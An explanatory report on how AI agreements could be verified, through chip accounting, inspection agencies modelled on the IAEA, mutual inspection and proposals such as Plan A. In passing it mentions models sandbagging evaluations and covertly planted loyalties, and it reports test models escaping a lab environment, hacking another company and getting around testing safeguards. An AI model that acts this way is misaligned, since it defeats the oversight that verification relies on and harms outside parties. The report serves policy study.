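# Central Institutions for Verifying What AI Developers Train, What Their Systems Can Do and What They Intend

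## What a verifier of AI development would have to establish

Verifying AI development means checking whether the companies and governments that build advanced AI systems follow the rules they have accepted, which might be set out in a treaty, a national law or a company's public commitments. The verifier is the body or state that does the checking. The inspected party is the developer, data centre operator or state being checked.

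States want verification largely because they compete. A state that limits its own AI work while a rival carries on may end up weaker and no safer, so it has little reason to accept a limit unless it can confirm that the rival is complying too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developer failed to secure it. A country that secures its own systems gains little if it remains exposed to other countries' systems.

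### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. During training, the network processes data such as text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. Developers then refine the model with further training, for example on human feedback. The result is a file of weights. Running that file to produce answers or actions is called inference, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took.

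Both stages run on specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres and connect with fast networks. Analysts count chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 processor. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Sites of that size draw close to a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

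Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert such counts into chip time by dividing the FLOP by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that peak it reaches in practice. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it reaches a third of that, a run the size of Grok 4's takes almost six months on 100,000 chips and nearly 48 years on 1,000. Most verification proposals rely on the fact that the largest runs need too many chips to fit in a small room.

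But the run that produces a released model is only the last step. Developers first run experiments at smaller scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the shares of actual computing operations may differ. A verifier who looked only at final runs would still miss much of the work.

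### Why chips are easier to observe than ideas

Compute is the only one of the three inputs that an outsider has some hope of observing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons. Large data centres are detectable because they need land, cooling and electricity on an industrial scale. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Their performance can be measured in operations per second, memory and bandwidth, whereas no comparable unit exists for a research team's skill. Finally, a handful of firms dominate the chip supply chain, including design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires.

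Code, data and trained models have none of these properties. They are files that an employee can copy without anyone losing the original, and a research idea may not even need a file. Baker and colleagues also considered counting electricity, but a power station serves many customers besides AI companies, so accounting for all of its output would intrude on far more people.

Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest. A verifier could therefore compare a developer's account of its computing with the records of the company it rents chips from.

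All this is of limited help, because some operators could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, and finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips compute. The amount of compute that a dangerous model requires may also fall as chips and algorithms improve. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of compute at which a policy stops working because too many actors have enough chips to break the rule. Limits on research are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator who develops a forbidden technique on a small secret cluster and then uses it in a large training run at a monitored site, where an inspector who counted only chips and hours would notice nothing wrong.

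### Training, capability and intention

A verifier that knows where the chips are may still want to know what the developer trained on them, what the resulting model can do, and what the developer intends to do with it. A rule could concern any of these, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

To establish what a developer trained, a verifier would have to rely on records of past training: saved versions of the model, logs from the chips, copies of the data that passed between the chips, and measurements of power use. Someone with the code, the data and comparable chips can repeat part of the calculation and check whether it gives the reported result.

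Such records are only a rough guide to what the model can do. More compute lowers a model's average prediction error smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and researchers disagree about how much of this suddenness comes from how they score the tests. The verifier therefore has to run evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it behaves. Passing is good evidence that the model has an ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked badly, or the model or its developer may have deliberately held back (sandbagging). The verifier also needs to test more than the public product. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and alter the answers, and that testing a public product gives no information about models used only inside the company.

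Intentions are even harder to establish, because the same model can serve opposite purposes. A system that finds flaws in software helps people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. Arms control has long had this difficulty. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article for the Arms Control Association, observes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the "capability" to make biological weapons, so having it is little evidence of whether that country has broken a rule. Some negotiators have kept intentions out of the rules. The treaty banning nuclear tests prohibits explosions but not preparations for them, partly because a state might prepare in case it later withdrew from the treaty.

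Evidence about a developer's intentions has to come mostly from people, internal documents and conduct over time. A partial exception is the intention to give a model a secret loyalty, which is a disposition to covertly serve a particular person or group. Training a model this way would leave some trace in the weights or the training data, although an inspector might not be able to find it.

### The four subgoals

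Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divided the verifier's task into four subgoals. First, the inspected party reports in confidence which large groups of chips it owns and what it has used them for. The verifier must then establish that the reports are accurate, that the reported activities follow the rules, and that the reports leave nothing out.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | A violation it should expose |
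|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared models and outputs came about as claimed | A developer reports one training run and carries out another |
| 1B | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | A developer truthfully declares training data that contains prohibited biological sequences |
| 2A | Known AI data centres are fully accounted for | An operator leaves a large training run out of its report |
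| 2B | No hidden AI data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist that could serve for violations | A state builds a secret data centre |

If all four hold, then nobody has used large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, to break the rules. Limiting verification to this scale spares small users from intrusion, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous.

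The scheme also shows where a set of checks is weak. A cheat needs only one way to evade the checks and will prefer the easiest. If a verifier had a 95% chance of catching a violation under each of three subgoals and a 30% chance under the fourth, its chance of catching a well-informed cheat would be close to 30%. This estimate is approximate because a cheat could also combine several small violations. Strong checks on declared training runs therefore do little to help a verifier that cannot find hidden chips.

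Other researchers now use these subgoals to state what a technique is for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, addresses 1A and 2A. It proposes recording a short, timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator must later show that its declared work matches the traffic.

The framework takes the rules as given, but a rule such as "no training run above a certain number of FLOP" may fail to capture the harm that worried the negotiators. It also covers only models, data and code, so a developer could satisfy all four subgoals and still plan to misuse a model that complies with every rule.

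### Monitoring, judging and enforcing

Writers on arms control distinguish monitoring from verification, but they define verification differently. Ifft defines monitoring as gathering data, and verification as judging, at the political level, whether a party is meeting its obligations. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook prepared in 2002 by the United Nations research institute UNIDIR, defines verification more broadly to include both gathering information and making the judgement, with monitoring as one part of the process.

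It matters more who gathers evidence, judges compliance and enforces the agreement than what these jobs are called. Under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, inspectors could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Ifft explains that this made inspections less confrontational, and that judging a violation might require information that inspectors could not see on site. Enforcement is a further step, which may involve sanctions, export controls or a reciprocal breach of the agreement. Baker and colleagues leave enforcement to other institutions, as nuclear inspectors do, but note that some proposed chips would combine verification and enforcement by physically blocking forbidden computations.

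A verifier can fail by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm. Ifft recalls Cold War officials and commentators who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attacks on satellites. He thinks governments later made the opposite error and avoided inconvenient evidence. Given the same evidence, a verifier that accuses more readily will miss fewer violations but make more false accusations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want violations detected before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. By that standard, a correct finding that arrives too late is close to a miss.

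No verifier can avoid these errors entirely. It can find proof that a party has broken a rule, but if it finds none, it may simply have visited the wrong site or come at the wrong time. UNIDIR argues that imperfect verification can still deter cheating, because a party considering it cannot be sure of going unnoticed. That argument holds only for parties that care about the consequences of getting caught.

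### From verifiable claims to the pacing letter

The current discussion goes back to a 2020 report on "verifiable claims" by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, who were concerned with more than treaties. Companies had published ethical principles for AI, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. Among other things, the researchers asked how a developer could verify that its competitors were not cutting corners to gain an advantage. They discussed ten mechanisms, including third-party audits, secure hardware and precise measurement of the compute a project uses.

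The focus moved to compute in 2023, when Yonadav Shavit proposed a protocol for checking training runs using records kept by the chips. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4's training run used about five times that many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* had by then collected further proposals, including an international register of AI chips, and warned that such controls could concentrate power. Wasil and colleagues then compared ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, sorting them by the cooperation each requires. A state can study satellite images on its own, but it needs the other side's consent for an inspection, and it needs rules for chip manufacturers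 before chips can report their own location.

Harack (2026) reported in *AI Verification* that by April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined had run agreed code on private data in a working demonstration, without revealing the data to each other. He thought the technology was good enough for commercial models but doubted that it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

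Three months later, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. By August the letter had more than 1,300 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI had disclosed, a week before the letter, that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company.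 OpenAI and Anthropic both issued statements supporting the letter's aim.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a pause. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the letter in August 2026 and found "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. It still judged the risks serious enough to justify preparation, and recommended that the US government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre.

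The letter did not specify who would do the verifying, and there are four main positions on this. The first is to give the task to a single international agency with its own inspectors. The second is to have rival states check each other directly, each relying on evidence it has gathered or tested itself. The third is to leave the work to national regulators, supported by several independent auditors so that no single body's judgement is final. The fourth is to build no powerful verifier at all, out of concern that it could become a greater danger than the violations it was meant to catch.

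## The case for one international inspection agency

In September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries asked UN members to consider creating an institution that would set standards for frontier AI, enable verification, and convene governments when models cross agreed levels of capability. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya among the signatories. The United States and China did not sign. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the statement with Finland's president, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The statement has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call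 for global oversight of frontier AI models* explains that it does not create an agency or set capability thresholds, and that governments would still have to negotiate both.

Researchers have drafted such institutions in some detail. Two of the fullest designs are a licensing system for frontier AI and a treaty to halt its development. Both borrow heavily from the International Atomic Energy Agency, so its methods and record are the best available evidence on whether an AI agency could work.

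### What one agency could do that many could not

AI chips often cross several borders between the factory and the data centre. A national regulator can count the chips that arrive in its own country, but it cannot tell whether chips shipped elsewhere reached their destination. An agency that received every country's records could match each sale with a delivery and investigate any sale that had none. It would be better placed than any single government to judge whether the world's reports are complete.

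There are also few people who know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or examine a chip for tampering, and one shared staff would cost less than a separate staff in every country. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders who signed the September statement want countries in every region to have access to the scientific expertise and trusted evaluation needed to judge the technology.

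Who employs the inspectors matters a great deal to smaller states. A country without spy satellites or a large intelligence service cannot check on the United States or China by itself. If those two check only each other, every other country has to trust the results they report, and they might agree to overlook something that harms a third country. Smaller states also have data centres that others may want to inspect, and they would probably rather admit staff from an agency they belong to than officials from a rival.

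The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes the related argument that a common and trusted source of information about AI development could lower the risk of an arms race between the major powers. The board outlines a reporting system that could serve as a start. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check the notification before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible.

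It is less sure about chips that would certify their own computations. Experts gave the board estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. Such chips would be most useful where the parties cannot find an inspector they all trust, so the case for a large agency would be weaker if the chips worked.

### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) begins with national law. Each government would require developers to give notice of any training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP. Over time this requirement would grow into a risk assessment, and perhaps a licence to begin training. Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft, and auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Independent testers would examine each finished model, and the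 regulator could block its release. A company that did not cooperate could not buy enough chips to train a frontier model.

The second institution, an International AI Agency, would write common standards for these national systems and monitor whether states and companies follow them. It would also promote research and help more countries share in the benefits of AI. This copies the IAEA's "dual mandate" to spread civilian nuclear technology as well as police it, and gives states with no frontier developers a reason to join.

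Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation between the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models. It would start by comparing what companies publish with what they had promised, then add remote monitoring, and finally inspections. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, where they might examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring features. This would limit the trade secrets they could learn. The agency would certify national systems and also check companies and data centres itself.

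The agency's main sanction would come from a third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. They would give each chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Later they would record every change of owner, audit the records at random, and require chips that can prove their location. Belfield thinks the threat would work because chips go out of date so quickly that a state could not rely on a stockpile for long.

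The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs themselves, at a few heavily protected sites. If it absorbed the existing private projects, it would also leave fewer developers to verify.

Critics have objected since 2023 that AI is intangible software and nothing like uranium. Belfield replies that training depends on physical chips, whose supply is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Another objection is that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Belfield expected testing to supply the evidence, and this has partly happened. The leaders who signed the September statement cited recent cases of AI systems that had circumvented testing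 safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

China is a harder problem for the plan. Belfield thought the agency would probably begin as a group of American allies, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip export controls, and American fears of espionage. But one of the main reasons for having an agency is to track the whole chip stock, which it could not do without China. It would also be using chip exports against the state whose cooperation it needed most. Belfield replies that the existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

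Belfield also says that building these institutions may take years or decades. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. He was counting partly on the American order requiring developers to report large training runs, but it ended four months after he wrote.

### A draft treaty to halt the largest training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) starts with the United States and China instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would postpone such AI until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

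The states that join would form a coalition with two organs. The Executive Council, which at first would consist of only the United States and China, would set policy and the budget and approve inspections of suspicious sites. The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs and proposing changes to the rules. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, subject to recall by the council at any time.

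The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state submits the code and data beforehand, American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
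| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, with the same possible exceptions |

The commentary on the middle band contradicts the article, because it describes such runs as needing to be reported but not approved. The upper limit is strict on either reading. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the limit, and even DeepSeek-V3, a much cheaper Chinese model, used three times the permitted compute.

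A limit on chips supports the limits on training. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s at their theoretical peak would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a violator with one small unregistered cluster could not complete a large training run quickly.

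These numbers would soon go out of date, which is a good argument for a permanent agency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 80 times as much computation today. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well. It also lets the Director-General change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

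The agency would still have little independence from its two most powerful members. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Under the draft's current article on the council, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Smaller states would get an inspector but have little say in what it does. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to verify each other's compliance, so the design combines central inspection with checks between rivals.

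Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty did not exist when they wrote it. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek reprint of a *Foreign Affairs* article, Trager (2026) still saw little hope in December 2026 that the United States and China would make a binding agreement on the pace of AI development. For the near term, Trager recommends a more modest international body that would set standards, as existing boards do for global finance.

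### How the nuclear agency works

Under the NPT, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must declare its nuclear material and open it to IAEA inspection. Each facility submits a list of the type, quantity, form and location of its material, which inspectors check by counting and measuring. The agency then takes the opening stock, adds what arrived, and subtracts what left and what is still there. Whatever remains is material that someone has mismeasured, lost or taken. The agency treats 8 kilograms of missing plutonium as enough for a possible bomb.

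Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows the next inspector whether anyone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them from doing so. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, since stray particles can reveal how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sorts the agency's information into three streams: what states report, what inspectors collect, and what comes from other sources, such as the press or other governments. In Krawec's view, the system works because analysts compare these streams, so a false declaration has to be consistent with a great deal of other evidence to escape notice.

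The agency has a harder time getting into places that a state has not declared. It can request a special inspection but has rarely done so. Since 1997 it has also offered states an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at short notice, but states can decline it. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoes them.

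Krawec reviewed 24 of the agency's tools for possible use with AI and describes three of them in detail. The most promising is a database of public information, which for AI might include model announcements, patents and chip shipments. Researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, because companies already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more. Krawec gives a low rating to a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest equivalent of nuclear material accounting.

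The rating is low because no central body has the power to demand such inventories. It is weak evidence of whether the tool would work if governments created such a body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which considers what a treaty could use, rates chip registries highly because they resemble nuclear material accounting.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they are separate items that can carry serial numbers. Uranium in powder or liquid form leaves residue in pipes and can never be measured exactly. But a developer can break the rules with chips that never leave their racks, whereas a bomb-maker has to take plutonium out of the declared stock.

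*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises the further objection that an inspector has to be about as capable as the developer to establish what an AI system can do, whereas an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one. This objection applies mainly to rules about capability. An agency that enforced only limits on chips and training runs, as in the draft treaty, could avoid much of it.

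The politics would also differ. The nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer, so the IAEA does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers first, because the frontier developers are there.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Scher and colleagues note that experts generally credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it might have been. India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it. That is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues would not be satisfied with a similar one for superintelligence, because they think even one country building it would be about as dangerous as a nuclear war.

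Iraq shows how a state can pass its inspections and still cheat. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked the material Iraq had declared and reported nothing missing. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors were visiting. They had access to the declared material and did not search the other buildings. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this failure. An AI agency that checked only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

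In North Korea, the agency's methods worked. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993, and the council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for some years under inspectors' watch. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

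Other governments therefore had thirteen years after the referral to prevent the first test, but did not. An AI agency might have far less time, because a large training run can end within months, perhaps before the agency has negotiated access to the data centre.

The agency was slower to discover what Iran was doing. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors went there the following year. The agency's board referred the matter to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. In 2015, in return for relief from the sanctions, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and some of the closest monitoring the IAEA had ever carried out. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

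The United States left the deal anyway in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in soon afterwards. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. For several years the agency had verified a detailed agreement between states that deeply distrusted each other, but its findings could not keep either side in it.

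### Direct and indirect inspection

The experience in Iraq also bears on how far an agency should rely on national regulators. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes direct from indirect verification. In direct verification, a state or an international body examines another state's activities itself. Indirect verification goes through an intermediary, usually a national regulator. The international body then judges only whether a state has put the agreed standards into its own law, much as international organisations do for civil aviation, shipping and finance.

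Verifiers tend to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, while inspected parties tend to prefer indirect verification because it helps them protect their secrets. Harack and colleagues do not take a side. Indirect verification may be adequate when the worry is a careless company in a country whose government wants to enforce the rules. It is much less reassuring when the government itself may be cheating, as Iraq's was, because the national regulator answers to it.

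Direct inspection does not require foreign officials to read a developer's files. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, where the verifier and the inspected party would both examine the equipment and neither could bring anything in or out without the other's consent. An international institution could run the building and leave the judgement to the states.

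Harack and colleagues are also neutral on whether an international institution is desirable. They think one is particularly valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. It would have to be open enough for its members to trust it, without leaking the secrets it handles. The United States and China might not need one for an agreement between just the two of them, but other countries would then have no inspector of their own.

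## The case for rivals checking each other directly

A state that suspects its rival of secretly building superintelligence will want to see the evidence for itself. If an international inspector reports finding nothing wrong, the state has to trust that the inspector was competent, that nobody bribed or deceived them, and that the agency's other members did not soften the report. The United States and China are unlikely to stake their security on that trust. Supporters of mutual verification would therefore have the rivals inspect each other directly, each using its own people and equipment, without an agency.

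Shared equipment would raise the same problem as a shared inspector. In decades of arms control talks, Washington and Moscow never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. The fear was reasonable, since researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuitry and escapes ordinary optical inspection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that needs no mutually trusted chips. Each side secures its own few, very simple devices for jobs such as fingerprinting data and controlling what information gets out. These devices are separate from the powerful chips that repeat calculations, so each side has as little as possible to protect.

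Direct inspection also lets governments respond faster to what they find. The IAEA could only refer North Korea to the Security Council. A government that catches its rival itself can respond at once, without persuading anyone else, though it can respond just as quickly to a false alarm.

Rivals still have to agree on how much inspection to allow. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Every visit offered both reassurance and a chance to spy, and each government chose its number by a political judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not by a technical calculation. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. The two governments did not accept each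 other's inspectors as residents for another quarter of a century.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Destroying the existing missiles would achieve little if a factory went on making new ones, so each side gained the right to watch one of the other's plants around the clock. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* states that each could keep up to 30 inspectors there. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20 missiles, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where an American company had made rocket motors for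 the Pershing II. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* records that the first Soviet team, of 22 men, reached Utah on 2 July 1988.

The inspectors worked outside the factories, where they patrolled the perimeter, watched the exits and checked what came out. In Utah, they inspected every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile and could ignore the rest, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

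Votkinsk was harder, because the plant still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Americans needed to know that a railcar said to contain an SS-25 did not contain an SS-20. They installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Those two measurements were enough to tell a permitted missile from a banned one, so the inspectors did not need to take it apart.

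This arrangement gave both governments what they most wanted. The Americans could check every large missile that left the plant, and the Soviets could keep foreigners out of the workshops and away from most details of a missile they still relied on. Reciprocity also helped, because each side knew that if it obstructed the other's inspectors, its own inspectors could face the same treatment at the other plant. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah.

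The two sides had a serious dispute over installing and starting to use the X-ray machine, and they signed a detailed agreement on equipment and procedures only in December 1989, about 18 months after the inspections began. They settled such matters by negotiating with each other in a joint commission in Geneva, without a neutral judge.

Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that by June 1991 both countries had destroyed all the missiles the treaty covered. The factory inspections ended in 2001, when their agreed term ran out. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew, and NTI's *INF Treaty* dates the treaty's end to August 2019. So the inspections did what they were meant to do, but they covered only one plant in each country and had stopped long before the dispute that ended the treaty.

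Missiles are also unusually easy to inspect, because they are large and have to leave the factory through a gate. The closest equivalent at a data centre is the cables that carry data in and out, where each side could record the traffic with its own devices. But the rules for AI may concern calculations inside the building, and no single measurement separates a permitted training run from a forbidden one as clearly as the diameter of a rocket stage separated an SS-25 from an SS-20.

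### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for mutual verification is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published as *AI 2040* in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others wrote it. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between AI companies ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do instead, not a forecast. It assumes that the United States makes wise decisions, while China acts in its own interest and cheats when it would benefit. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

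In *Executive summary*, by the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1, the two countries make their deal in 2029. They first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs. They then take joint control of the chip supply by ordering the few firms that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both governments send auditors to check.

They find the existing chips by looking for large data centres and following the manufacturers' sales records. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5% of the chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario. The chips then move to licensed data centres, where each government can send inspectors and install monitoring equipment. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimated that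 this equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The equipment is not yet ready to install. Alexander thinks getting it ready would take one or two years, and Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that a serious effort would need a few years. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

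In the scenario, training resumes in the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. The governments want most progress to come from more chips rather than better algorithms, because a covert project could copy an algorithm but would struggle to obtain the chips. The American computing allowance therefore grows to 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, more than 3,000 times the capacity of the largest data centre known in 2026. In the mid-2030s the countries stop at models about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

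This plan is very different from the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, which would halt large training runs for as long as the research takes. Alexander gives three reasons for moving faster. Treaties tend to break down, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A covert project using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. And dangerous training will eventually need too little hardware for anyone to monitor. AI Futures Project still treats a long halt as a serious alternative, and one of its members wrote that such a halt might even be better than Plan A.

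### Hostage data centres

Each country also needs a reason not to leave the deal once it has billions of new chips. The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the doctrine that nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia, so neither country could leave the deal and race ahead with the hardware it had built up.

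*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that the nuclear comparison holds. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know this. No instrument shows as clearly that an AI project has become dangerous, so the decision would depend on experts who disagree. A government might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain from a collapse that destroyed both countries' chips.

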